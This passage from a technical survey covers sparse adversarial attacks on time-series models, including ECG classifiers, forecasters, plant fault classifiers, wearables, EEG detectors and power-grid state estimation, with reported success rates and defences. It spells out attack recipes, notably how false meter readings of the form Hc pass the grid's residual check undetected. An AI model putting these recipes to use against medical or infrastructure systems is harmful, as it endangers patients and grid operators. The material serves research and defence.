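Tamura and colleagues built the attack on one convolutional network and tested the altered characters once on other models. For handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 25.5% on the original network, and to 70.2% on a recurrent network and 68.8% on a transformer, neither of which the attack had used. The best of seven dense attacks left the recurrent network at 80.6% and the transformer at 83.3%. Choosing time steps by gradient size instead of by the support estimates reduced the original network's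 accuracy only to 64.6%. The researchers measured by computer how similar the drawn characters looked, and left a test with people to future work.

### Whether a few changes go unnoticed

Ding and colleagues argue that changing fewer positions makes an attack harder to detect. Wang and colleagues object that counting the changed time steps is not enough, because even one can be conspicuous. Gu and colleagues compare changing one point in a recording to changing a whole line of an image. ECG researchers argue that smoothness matters more than the number of changes.

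These arguments partly concern different observers and different sizes of change. The autoencoder responds to the total reconstruction error, while a person responds to the shape of the line. Ding and colleagues also tested changes to as many as 100 positions, rather than the single large spike that Wang and colleagues drew. Under the L2 limit of 0.08, one value could move by only 0.08, so the autoencoder should also catch a lone jump at the cap of 0.3.

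Wang and colleagues propose judging an altered recording by how well it fits its original class. If a recording $x'$ from class $i$ now receives the label $j$, their camouflage coefficient is

$$C(x') = \frac{\|x' - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x' - m_j\| / d_j},$$

where $m_i$ is the average recording of class $i$ and $d_i$ is the typical distance of that class's recordings from the average. A value below 1 means that the altered recording is still relatively closer to its original class.

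TSFool, an attack on recurrent networks, starts from a recording that the network misclassifies even though it looks typical of its class. The attack takes the nearest correctly classified recording of the same class and blends it towards the misclassified one until the network almost changes its label. It then adds a little noise to make the label change. On ten datasets, TSFool succeeded 87.76% of the time, with an average coefficient of 0.81, but it chose which recordings to attack. A version that had to attack every recording succeeded 83.93% of the time and made changes more than twice as large.

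Wang and colleagues tested the coefficient on 65 volunteers, using seven altered ECGs. They first asked whether each ECG fitted better with its original class or the class the network had assigned. The original class received 258 votes and the wrong class 164, with 33 neutral, and the original class got more votes on five of the seven ECGs. The volunteers then chose whether TSFool's or PGD's ECGs fitted the original class better. TSFool received 396 votes and PGD 45, with 14 neutral. This is strong evidence that TSFool's changes look more natural than PGD's, but the volunteers were much more divided on whether its ECGs belonged to their original class.

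Chen and colleagues measure smoothness directly. They take the difference between each change and the one before it, and calculate the variance of these differences:

$$d_{\text{smooth}} = \operatorname{Var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}).$$

In the cold store example, adding 2.0 to the sixth of the eight readings gives differences of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2 and 0, and a variance of 1.14. Adding 2.0 to every reading gives a variance of 0. The measure therefore penalizes an isolated spike but not a constant shift, however large. Chen and colleagues rule out such a shift by keeping the mean and variance of the ECG fixed.

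Crowd workers saw an original ECG with two altered versions and chose the one that looked closer to it. Five workers judged each of 600 sets, and in 81.34% of sets the majority chose the version made with the smoothness measure over one made with an L2 limit. Three cardiologists then diagnosed 12 original ECGs and 36 altered versions. They gave every altered ECG the same diagnosis as its original, including those made with the L2 limit. They relied mainly on the intervals between peaks and thought the small changes could be instrument noise.

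In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested whether clinicians could spot altered ECGs. Ordinary PGD added square steps that a heart could not plausibly produce. The researchers instead smoothed the changes by taking a weighted average over neighbouring time steps, and adjusted them so that the smoothed version would fool the network. This changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the ECGs it had classified correctly. Two specialists viewed 100 pairs of original and altered ECGs for each method. They identified the altered one 95% of the time for PGD and 62% for the smoothed attack, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

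Smoothing a change spreads it over more time steps, which is a problem for an attacker who can change only a few. Han and colleagues average the results of five smoothing windows, the widest of which covers 19 time steps. Their method would turn a single change of 1.0 into a bump 19 steps wide with a peak of about 0.17. An attacker who can change only one reading can't do this, and has to accept the spike or make it smaller.

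None of these studies showed people an attack with a strict limit on the number of changed time steps. PGD and the smoothed attacks can change the whole recording. Wang and colleagues' plotted example makes it plausible that people would notice a large isolated spike, but none of the studies measured how small a spike must be to go unnoticed.

Researchers also disagree about which changes look natural. Gu and colleagues argue that fast oscillations look like ordinary noise and are harder to notice than slow shifts, so SFAttack removes the slow part of the change. Chen and colleagues instead penalize fast oscillations. Only Chen and colleagues tested their choice on people, using ECGs. The answer may be different for a noisy signal such as speech, where people expect rapid variation.

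Concentrating the changes in a short stretch can also weaken an attack. Chen and colleagues simulated adding a disturbance to a live ECG, a kind of attack that *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) later tried on hardware. They shortened the disturbance in stages from 9,000 time steps, or 30 seconds, to 1,500. The success rate fell sharply for most pairs of original and target classes. It fell more slowly when the target was atrial fibrillation, possibly because a short episode is enough to give the whole recording that label. It fell least when the target was "other rhythm", a class that covers many abnormalities.

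## Changing a few past readings to mislead a forecast

Almost any change to the past readings moves a forecast a little, and often should, so an attacker has no margin to overcome. The attacker therefore has to decide which way to push the forecast and how far. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, note that the lack of a margin also makes it hard to tell a deliberate attack from ordinary noise.

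Suppose a simple linear model forecasts the cold store's next hourly temperature. It gives the latest reading a weight of 0.7, the one before it 0.2 and the one before that 0.1. The last three readings, oldest first, are 4.0, 4.1 and 4.1 degrees, so the forecast is 4.09. Raising the latest reading by 2.0 degrees lifts the forecast to 5.49, while raising the oldest by the same amount lifts it only to 4.29.

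### Setting a goal without knowing the future

Pushing this forecast up or down is simple, but an attacker who wants the largest error also needs to know which direction moves it further from the true value. If the temperature is about to reach 5.0, raising the forecast by 0.9 makes it more accurate.

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own forecast for the unaltered readings in place of the unknown true values. Its untargeted attack moves the new forecast as far as possible from the original one. The two forecasts are identical at the start, so the squared distance between them and its gradient are both zero. A gradient attack therefore needs a small random change to get started, and that change can determine whether the forecast goes up or down.

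A targeted attack instead tries to match a forecast that the attacker has chosen. Zhang and colleagues build these targets from the original forecast $\hat{x}_\tau$ for each future step $\tau$:

$$y_\tau = a\,\hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau).$$

The table applies their four kinds of target to a made-up forecast of 50, 52 and 54.

| Goal | Setting | Target forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | $a = 1.2$, $c = 0$ | 60, 62.4, 64.8 |
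| Flipping | $a = -1$, $c = 0$ | −50, −52, −54 |
| Drifting | $a = 1$, $c(\tau) = 2\tau$ | 52, 56, 60 |
| Shifting one step | $a = 1$, $c(2) = 10$ | 50, 62, 54 |

Flipping makes sense for data rescaled to an average of zero, where it turns a rise into a fall. Drift may be the most useful to an attacker, because it starts small and grows with the length of the forecast.

### nVITA: searching for one to five values

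Chen, Dost and colleagues introduced nVITA in *Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting* (2023). It adapts the one-pixel attack to forecasting and uses the same search method, differential evolution. Each change consists of three numbers: the time step, the channel and the amount to add. A candidate that changes $n$ values is therefore a list of $3n$ numbers:

$$[t_1, c_1, p_1,\; t_2, c_2, p_2,\; \ldots,\; t_n, c_n, p_n].$$

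With $n = 1$, the candidate (20, 2, 0.15) adds 0.15 to channel 2 at time step 20. An untargeted attack keeps the candidates that give a larger squared error, and a targeted attack keeps those that bring the forecast closer to the target. The search uses only the model's outputs, so it also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no usable gradients.

Chen, Dost and colleagues ran nVITA with one, three and five changed values and found it effective. Xiao and colleagues later measured the one-value version on four datasets, with one convolutional and two recurrent networks for each. They capped the change at a fraction $\beta$ of the data's average range. Their error measure is the model's error divided by the error from always predicting the average, so a model that scores 1 is no better than that constant guess. The table averages their results over the three networks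 for $\beta = 0.2$. The dense attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the last two columns are for an imitation of nVITA that the next part explains.

| Dataset | No attack | nVITA, one value | Dense attack | Imitation | Imitation, changes × 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German electricity use | 0.563 | 0.863 | 1.139 | 0.661 | 0.826 |
| New Zealand temperatures | 0.325 | 0.459 | 1.113 | 0.370 | 0.433 |
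| Dollar–yuan exchange rate | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| Oil price | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.055 |

On the electricity data, changing one value added about half as much error as changing every value. The convolutional network's error rose from 0.591 to 0.917, barely better than the constant guess. On the temperature data, changing one value added only about a sixth as much error as changing every value, and on the two price series it added almost none.

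Even the dense attack had little effect on the price forecasts. A price usually moves much less within a window than over several years, so if the cap follows the range within each window, as the paper's formula suggests, the permitted change is small compared with the long-run variation in the error measure. The size of the cap also mattered on the other datasets. With $\beta = 0.05$, changing one value raised the convolutional network's error on electricity only from 0.591 to 0.648.

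### Learning to imitate the search

nVITA has to search again for every window. Xiao and colleagues allowed 60 rounds with a population setting of 15, and the search took an average of 3.5 seconds per window on the electricity data and up to 16 seconds on the oil price. They therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict what nVITA would do:

1. Run nVITA on 100 windows and record which time step it changed in each, and by how much.
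2. Train the network on these examples. One output rates how sensitive each time step is, and the other gives the amount to add.
3. For a new window, change the time step with the highest rating by the predicted amount.

The third step takes less than a second and sends no queries to the target, but the first step still requires many. At 15 candidates per round, 100 full searches take about 90,000 queries, so the saving matters only to someone who plans to attack many more windows.

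The network imitating nVITA was weaker than nVITA itself, adding about a third as much error on the electricity data. Multiplying its changes by 1.75 closed most of the gap, but larger changes would have helped nVITA too. The network also often picked the wrong time step, matching nVITA's choice at most 20% of the time on the two price datasets.

The imitation's result against the convolutional network on the exchange rate looks too good. With $\beta = 0.05$, it raised the error from 0.081 to 0.095, while nVITA raised it to 0.082 and the dense attack to 0.092. The imitation's formula doesn't cap the predicted change, so its changes may have exceeded the limit that the other two attacks stayed within.

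### Choosing 10% of the time steps

*Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting* handles larger budgets with subspace pursuit, a method from signal processing for finding solutions with few nonzero entries. The standard version assumes that the effects of different changes add up. Applied to a forecast with a budget of $k$ time steps, it works as follows:

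1. Score each time step by how closely its effect on the forecast matches the desired shift. Select the $k$ best.
2. Calculate the best changes at those steps, and the part of the desired shift that they fail to produce.
3. Score all the time steps against this remainder, and add the $k$ best to the selection.
4. Calculate the best changes for the enlarged selection, then keep only the $k$ steps with the largest changes.
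5. Recalculate the changes for these $k$ steps. Return to step 3 until the remainder stops shrinking.

For example, suppose an attacker who can change only two readings wants to raise the forecast by 1.0 in each of the next two hours and leave the third hour unchanged. Raising reading A by one unit raises the first hour's forecast by 1.0 and doesn't affect the others. Reading B does the same for the second hour. Raising reading C by one unit raises the first two hours by 0.7 each and the third by 0.14. C has the highest score and A and B tie, so the method selects C and one of the other two, say A. The best changes to these two readings leave the second hour 0.04 too low and the third 0.19 too high. The next round adds B. The best solution using all three readings is to raise A and B by one unit each and leave C unchanged, so the method drops C, which a greedy method that never reconsidered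 its choices would have kept.

In a neural forecaster, the effects of changing several readings don't simply add up, and services such as GPT-4 and TimeGPT don't give customers gradients. An attack on these services has to estimate the effects from queries and update the estimates as the window changes.

The experiments cover three kinds of forecaster. LLMTime writes the readings out as text and asks a general language model to continue the sequence. The researchers ran it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa and Mistral. TimeGPT is a transformer trained on time series, and TimeLLM adapts a language model to accept time series. Changing 10% of the input, or about nine steps in a window of 96, made the forecasts significantly worse across several datasets. The attack in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* had to change 40% of the time steps to come close to the effect of a dense attack,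 so changing more than 10% would probably do more damage here too.

The result may not apply to language models later than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which date from 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues tested six newer models trained on time series from many fields: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. The attacks changed a limited share of time steps, each by a limited amount, and all six models were vulnerable. Small changes could reverse a forecast's trend, shift the forecast in time or alter its height. The results suggest that models may resist these attacks better if they are trained on several tasks or use structural sparsity, where only part of the network handles each input.

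Their attack changes the most recent time steps rather than searching for the best ones, because the researchers found that steps closer to the forecast tend to be more vulnerable. The simple cold store model has the same weakness because it puts 70% of its weight on the latest reading. Where an older reading matters more, such as the one from the same hour on the previous day, an attack that searches should do better with the same budget.

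The limit on the size of each change is also unusual because it is proportional to the variance of the readings. Converting kilowatts to watts multiplies the readings by 1,000 but their variance by a million, so the same setting would allow changes 1,000 times as large relative to the data. Rescaling every window to the same variance avoids this problem. A limit based on the standard deviation would avoid it without any rescaling.

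Other recent work has returned to dense changes. *TSFAdv* (2026) attacks seven forecasting architectures with at most 200 queries by disturbing the frequencies each model is most sensitive to. Altering one frequency usually changes every reading in the window.

### Misleading one forecast through other channels

Many forecasters predict several related channels together, such as the prices of a group of stocks. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* shows that an attacker can mislead the forecast for one channel by changing only past readings of other channels. In its stock market example, the attacker misleads the forecast for a target company by trading in a few other companies to move their prices, so checking only the target's price history would not reveal the attack.

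The attacker may alter at most $\kappa$ of the other channels, and each reading can move by at most $\eta$. The basic attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the squared distance between the average forecast and the attacker's target. The forecaster gives a range of possible futures, so the attack estimates this average from samples.
2. Adjust all the readings to reduce the distance, limiting every change to $\eta$. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
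3. For each channel other than the target, add up the absolute changes.
4. Keep the changes in the $\kappa$ channels with the largest totals, and restore everything else, including the target channel.

PGD0 makes a similar selection after every step, whereas this attack selects only at the end. This is a drawback when the attack cannot reach its target, because the readings may keep moving until they hit the cap. A channel with a strong influence and one with a weak influence could then have the same total, and the ranking would no longer separate them.

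A second version learns a probability of altering each channel, then uses these probabilities to draw the set at random. It limits the expected number of altered channels to $\kappa$, but a single draw can exceed that. For example, suppose there are ten channels including the target, $\kappa = 2$, and each of the other nine has a 20% chance of selection. The attack then alters 1.8 channels on average, but it alters three or more in 26% of draws. The researchers found this version stronger than the basic one in some cases, though part of any advantage could come from draws that exceed the limit. They also found that attacks designed for a single channel didn't work well on these forecasters.

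### One reading appears in many windows

A forecaster usually makes a new prediction whenever a reading arrives. The window of past readings it uses moves forward one step each time, so with a window of 96 readings, each reading appears in 96 successive windows. Most attacks treat each window separately and may give the same reading a different value in each, but an attacker who alters the actual record can store only one value for each reading.

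Suppose a forecaster continues the latest trend in a straight line, so its forecast is twice the latest reading minus the one before. All readings are 10.0, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.5. To raise one forecast as far as possible, the attacker would raise the latest reading by 0.5 and lower the previous one by 0.5. But the latest reading for one forecast is the previous reading for the next, so raising it also lowers the next forecast.

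| Attack | Changes at hours 1, 2, 3, 4 | Forecasts for hours 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate values in each window | hours 2 and 3 need both +0.5 and −0.5 | 11.5, 11.5, 11.5 |
| One value per hour, all raised | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 10.5, 10.5, 10.5 |
| One value per hour, alternating | −0.5, +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | 11.5, 8.5, 11.5 |
| Only hour 2 raised | 0, +0.5, 0, 0 | 11.0, 9.5, 10.0 |

The first attack is impossible on a real record, which has only one value per hour. Under that constraint, the attacker in this example can still cause errors of 1.5, but only by pushing the forecasts alternately up and down. Keeping them all high reduces the effect to 0.5.

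The constraint also affects how researchers should count a sparse budget. Suppose an attack changes only the last 10% of each window, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Every new reading passes through that last 10% as the window moves forward, so attacking every window this way would mean altering the whole record. To stay within 10% of every window, an attacker can alter only about one reading in ten overall, and these readings won't always be in the most vulnerable positions. But one altered reading can affect several forecasts. In the cold store, raising one reading by 2.0 raises the next three forecasts by 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

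*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) builds the constraint into the attack. The attack keeps one list of changes for the whole record, divides the record into windows and computes the gradient for each window. For every reading, it adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain it, then moves the reading in the direction of a running total of these sums. In the trend example, an hour's reading has an effect of +2 on one forecast and −1 on the next. The sum is +1, so an attacker who wants higher forecasts would raise that reading.

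They tested the method on four forecasters with windows of 96 readings. The method could change each reading by up to 10% of its value. For comparison, they adapted eight earlier attacks by choosing at random among the conflicting values for each reading. The table gives the average increase in squared error. In the transfer tests, they computed the changes on one forecaster and applied them to the other three.

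| Dataset | White-box, best earlier attack | White-box, new method | Transfer, best earlier attack | Transfer, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.4% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.4% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Choosing values at random is a crude way to make the earlier attacks consistent, so the comparison probably favours the new method. The 25.7% average also depends heavily on one transformer, iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%, while the errors of the other three rose by 15% to 24%. Most of these increases are modest for an attack that can change every reading, and a sparse attack under the same constraint could change only a few.

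The method also needs later data. The gradient for one reading depends on windows that end as many as 95 steps later, and on the true values for another 96 steps after that. An attacker could therefore use it to alter a stored record, but not to alter readings as they arrive.

### Attacking as the readings arrive

*INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who works in real time and has only a limited number of recent readings. The attack is white-box, and the attacker's main task is to decide when to act. The target is a convolutional network that predicts household electricity use one step ahead.

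For each forecast, a second model gives a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. INTARG uses the width of this interval to decide when to attack. To attack about 10% of the time, it acts when the latest width is among the largest 10% in a running history. It then alters the input with the fast gradient sign method or one of two iterative versions of it.

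INTARG seems to attack when the forecaster is least sure, although Tokgoz and colleagues describe these as moments when the model is highly confident. A wide interval normally means that the model is uncertain, and they note that intervals widen in volatile periods. Many of the attacks came during peaks in demand, when a wrong forecast can do more harm.

The researchers report that INTARG raised the error by up to 2.42 times compared with an attack that ignores the intervals, while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps. The table shows the root-mean-square error at the attacked steps for attacks that use the fast gradient sign method on data from a single household. The cap is a share of the data's range.

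| Largest change | Non-selective attack | INTARG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.117 | 0.253 | 2.16 |
| 10% | 0.174 | 0.288 | 1.66 |
| 15% | 0.237 | 0.297 | 1.25 |

The largest ratio for this household was 2.17, with an iterative attack. The figure of 2.42 comes from a second dataset, averaged over 25 houses in the Austin area. Both occurred at the smallest cap.

Some of this advantage probably comes from measuring the error at steps that were already hard to predict. The tables don't include the error at those steps without an attack. Tripling the cap doubled the error of the non-selective attack but raised INTARG's by only 17%, which suggests that much of INTARG's error would have occurred without the attack. The description of the non-selective attack is also inconsistent, since it attacks every step in one passage and about as often as INTARG in another.

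The 10% limit applies to how often INTARG attacks. Each attack normally changes many readings, so the share of altered readings could be much higher. For example, if each attack alters a whole window of 20 readings, one attack every ten steps is enough to alter every reading in the record.

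## Attacks through one sensor among many

A factory or a power grid combines readings from many sensors, and an attacker may be able to tamper with only one sensor. The budget is then the number of sensors the attacker can tamper with, rather than the number of individual readings. The attacker often can't choose which sensor, whereas the attacker in the earlier stock market example could pick the most useful companies to trade in.

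### One variable in a fault classifier

Fault classifiers use a plant's sensor readings to identify what has gone wrong. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, made such classifiers fail by changing a single variable. They consider an intruder who adds a small offset to one sensor, such as a thermometer. The attack needs only the classifier's outputs.

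Zhuo and colleagues used two datasets. The first comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables that researchers have used as a standard test since 1993. They took 21 of its fault types plus normal operation, with about 500 samples of each. The second dataset describes 1,941 faulty steel plates by 27 attributes, such as the size and brightness of the defect, and sorts them into seven types. They rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1. The most accurate classifier, a neural network, correctly classified 75.8% of the Tennessee Eastman test samples and 78.4% of the steel plates.

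Engineers often monitor a plant on a plot that compresses all the variables into two or three coordinates $z_i$. The attack therefore starts with the variables that move the plotted point least. It measures the effect of variable $j$ by

$$v_j = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}\right|.$$

Suppose the coordinates are $z_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $z_2 = 0.3x_1 - 0.1x_2$. The effects are 0.9 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$, so the attack tries $x_2$ first. If no permitted change to $x_2$ alters the label, the attack restores $x_2$ and tries $x_1$.

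This order made the changes much harder to see on the plot. In a standard linear projection of the Tennessee Eastman data, the average distance between the altered points and the originals fell from 0.1095, when the attack tried variables in random order, to 0.0068. In an autoencoder's plot, it fell only from 0.1725 to 0.0702. An alarm on the sensor itself could still catch the change. The order affects which variable the attack alters, but not whether it succeeds, as long as it tries them all.

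Zhuo and colleagues limited each change to a percentage of the variable's rescaled value. With a limit of 10%, the attack succeeded on 36.5% of the Tennessee Eastman samples that the neural network had classified correctly, leaving its accuracy under attack at about 48%. With a limit of 20%, the attack succeeded on 62.6% of them, leaving accuracy at about 28%. Two older kinds of classifier were harder to fool, but large changes fooled them too.

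The percentage changes in the physical readings could be smaller than these. If a temperature ranges from 120 to 130 degrees, a reading of 125 becomes 0.5 after rescaling. A 10% change is then 0.05, or half a degree, which is 0.4% of the original reading.

However, the success rates include every sample where changing one variable works, no matter which variable it is. An intruder who controls one particular sensor would succeed less often, and how much less depends heavily on the sensor. Variables 17 and 48 were the easiest to exploit, while variables 3 and 26 were among the hardest.

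The attack's success also depends on the fault. Faults 15, 16 and 21 were easy to disguise as other faults, and the network also classified them with less confidence. Fault 7 was the hardest to disguise. Fault 21 was easy to turn into fault 20, but the reverse was difficult. Plots of the network's decisions suggest that this is because samples of fault 21 lie in a narrow region close to several boundaries, while samples of fault 20 lie well inside a wide one. The region for fault 11 seems to almost surround fault 4. When a variable could move across its whole range, changing any one of nearly 31 variables, on average, was enough to turn fault 4 into fault 11.

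The steel-plate classifiers were harder to fool, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to their higher accuracy, but the neural network was only 2.6 points more accurate on the steel data. An attacker also has fewer variables to try there and only six wrong labels to reach, compared with 21.

### Why one variable can beat all of them

Zhuo and colleagues compared their one-variable attack with two dense attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, at the same L2 size. Their attack succeeded nearly as often as PGD on the Tennessee Eastman data and more often on the steel plates. This is surprising because sparsity can't strengthen the best attack on a linear model under an L2 limit.

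This is probably because these dense attacks use the L2 limit inefficiently. The fast gradient sign method moves every variable by the same amount, including those that hardly affect the output. The table shows the effect in the two linear models from earlier, for a perturbation with a total L2 size of $r$.

| Weights | All four moved equally | Largest weight only | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
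| 0.2, 0.1, 3, 0.1 | $1.70r$ | $3.00r$ | $3.01r$ |
| 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | $1.70r$ | $0.85r$ | $1.70r$ |

Changing one variable works better than changing all of them only when the network's sensitivity is concentrated in a few variables, as seems to be the case for the Tennessee Eastman network. Its gradients for variables 17 and 48 were much larger than for the others. For fault 5, the gradient for variable 48 was about ten times that for variable 2. In its usual form, PGD also moves all the values in equal steps, so the comparison doesn't show that changing one variable would beat the best dense attack.

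### Training on the most sensitive variables

As a defence, Zhuo and colleagues trained the network on samples in which they altered only the half of the variables with the largest average gradients for each fault. This made the one-variable attack succeed less often. It also raised accuracy on unaltered Tennessee Eastman samples by 0.63 points over ordinary training and by 2.27 points over training with the fast gradient sign method. The gains on steel plates were 0.16 and 1.76 points.

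Training with changes to every variable gave better protection against attackers who could make larger changes, but slightly lower accuracy in normal use. The method works only for models that learn in repeated rounds, so it can't protect the two older kinds of classifier.

### Small changes to all the plant's sensors

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024), Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues later tested dense attacks on a larger version of the Tennessee Eastman data, with 28 fault types. Each input to their networks was a window of 32 time steps from all 52 sensors, or 1,664 numbers. The table gives accuracy when each number could change by up to 0.06 standard deviations. For the substitute attack, the researchers computed the changes on a network they had trained to imitate the target.

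| Network | No attack | Random noise | Fast gradient sign | Substitute | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 89% | 76% | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| Recurrent | 91% | 54% | 46% | 49% | 42% |
| Convolutional | 90% | 55% | 44% | 46% | 42% |

An attacker without access to the network's internals did almost as much damage as one with its gradients. Even random noise cut the accuracy of two networks to about 55%, which means much of their weakness doesn't depend on a carefully computed attack.

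The benchmark doesn't include an attack on one sensor. With the same L2 size, such an attack could move all 32 of that sensor's readings by $0.06 \times \sqrt{52} \approx 0.43$ standard deviations each. Whether this would be enough to fool the networks depends on how concentrated their sensitivity is in that sensor. The results of Zhuo and colleagues suggest that it might be enough for some sensors, but their network and data were different.

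Pozdnyakov and colleagues found that adversarial training with PGD at many strengths kept accuracy at 71% or more under every attack they tried, even with changes of 0.3 standard deviations. But it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered data from 90% to 77%. Combining weaker adversarial training with rounding of the inputs kept accuracy on unaltered data at 89%, but accuracy fell to 42% under PGD at full strength.

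Another defence, distillation, trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first. With this defence, the convolutional network kept 81% accuracy against full-strength PGD but only 26% against the substitute attack, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

### One wearable device out of three

In these plant tests, the attacker could use all the readings to calculate the changes. An intruder who has hacked one device might not see the other sensors' readings. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan and colleagues, 2022) tested this case on a network that recognizes 12 activities, such as walking and cycling, from devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. The attacker knew the network but could read and change only the ankle device's data.

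The attack uses a second network, called a generator, to turn ankle readings into changes:

1. Record ankle readings from the person under attack.
2. Estimate what the chest and wrist devices would have reported at the same time, using a model trained on other people.
3. Train the generator so that the recognition network outputs the target activity when it receives the altered ankle data and the estimated data.
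4. During the attack, feed the generator live ankle readings and add its changes to them.

The researchers attacked data from two people left out of the recognition network's training. In the easiest case for the attacker, they trained the generator on real chest and wrist readings instead of estimates, although it still received only ankle data during the attack. In this case, more than half of the attempts succeeded even for the hardest pair of activities, and every attempt to make the network classify arm raising as knee bending worked.

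The attack succeeded less often when the attacker had to estimate the untouched devices' readings, and less often still when the estimates came from a model trained on three people instead of five. With the poorer estimates, the attacker could still usually get arm raising classified as walking, but mostly failed to get it classified as jogging or jumping. The altered ankle data was enough on its own to suggest walking. For other targets, the attack also depended on readings from the untouched devices, so errors in the estimates mattered more.

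The ankle was probably a good choice for the attacker. Networks that used only the ankle device recognized activities better than those that used only the chest or wrist device, and the researchers didn't report attacks through the other two. The ankle device also has a three-axis accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, so hacking it gives control of nine channels, a large share of the network's input.

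### A sparse attack on brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that detect epileptic seizures from maps of this activity. Each map shows the power of one brain rhythm across the scalp. A five-second sample from 22 electrodes becomes 20 maps, one for each of four rhythms in each second.

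Their sparse attack uses differential evolution to choose a few electrodes and seconds and change the power of the four rhythms there. With five choices, it directly changes at most 20 of the sample's 440 power values. The best success rate was 80%, compared with 59% for a dense attack on the same network.

The 80% figure isn't good evidence about an attacker who controls only a few electrodes. When a chosen change exceeds the permitted size, the attack spreads the excess over all the other electrodes, which such an attacker couldn't do. In the version with five choices, this step raised the success rate by 30 to 50 percentage points and made the total distortion about five times as large.

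The attack's success also depended on how the network received the data. Altered recordings that fooled the map-based networks fooled networks that read the raw EEG at most 1% of the time. A modified attack raised this rate to 64%.

### How power grids check their readings

Kurniawan and colleagues suggest looking for contradictions between a hacked device and the others, but leave this to future work. Power grids already have a check of this kind. A control centre collects readings from meters and uses them to estimate the state of the grid, mainly the voltage angles at its buses, the junctions where lines meet. In a widely used linear approximation,

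$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $z$ holds the $m$ meter readings, $x$ holds the $n$ unknown state variables and $e$ holds the meters' errors. The matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the state, and comes from the layout and electrical properties of the lines. There are usually many more meters than unknowns.

The centre calculates the state that fits the readings best:

$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z,$$

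where $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters. It then compares the actual readings with those that this state would produce. If the residual $\|z - H\hat{x}\|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, at least one reading is probably bad. Engineers set $\tau$ to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this check. Suppose the attacker adds a list of changes $a = Hc$ to the readings, for any $c$. Putting $z + Hc$ into the formula gives an estimate of $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

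$$\|(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c)\| = \|z - H\hat{x}\|.$$

The residual is unchanged, however large $c$ is. The false readings are exactly what the meters would show if the state had really changed by $c$, so no test based on the residual can distinguish the attack from a real change.

### A grid with three meters

Consider three buses joined in a triangle. One is the reference, with an angle of zero, and the other two have unknown angles $x_1$ and $x_2$. With suitable units, the flow on each line equals the difference between the angles at its ends. Three meters then report $x_1$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2$:

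$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Hc = \begin{pmatrix} c_1 \\ c_1 - c_2 \\ c_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second reading should always equal the first minus the third. The table shows what happens when the true state is (5, 2), the meters have no errors and the centre gives their readings equal weight.

| Attack | Readings | Estimated state | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
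| None | 5, 3, 2 | (5, 2) | 0 |
| 3 added to meter 1 | 8, 3, 2 | (7, 3) | 1.73 |
| 3 added to meters 1 and 2 | 8, 6, 2 | (8, 2) | 0 |

An attacker cannot completely hide a change to a single meter, because if any two entries of $Hc$ are zero, then $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both zero, and so is the remaining entry. For any two meters, however, the attacker can choose changes that are completely hidden.

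Now suppose meter 2 fails and the centre removes it. The remaining meters report $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly, so every pair of readings fits some state exactly. The residual is therefore always zero, and an attacker can add 3 to meter 1 without raising an alarm. The residual is also always zero if meter 1 or meter 3 fails instead.

Even with all three meters, a small change to one can pass because the check must allow for ordinary errors. If the threshold is 1, an attacker can change meter 1's reading by up to 1.73, which shifts the estimate of $x_1$ by 1.15. In a 2011 journal version with the same title, Liu and colleagues proved that the error an attacker can cause this way is limited. The error has no limit when the attacker controls enough meters to hide a change perfectly.

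### The fewest meters as a measure of security

The smallest number of meters that an attacker must change to stay hidden is

$$\min_{c \neq 0} \|Hc\|_0,$$

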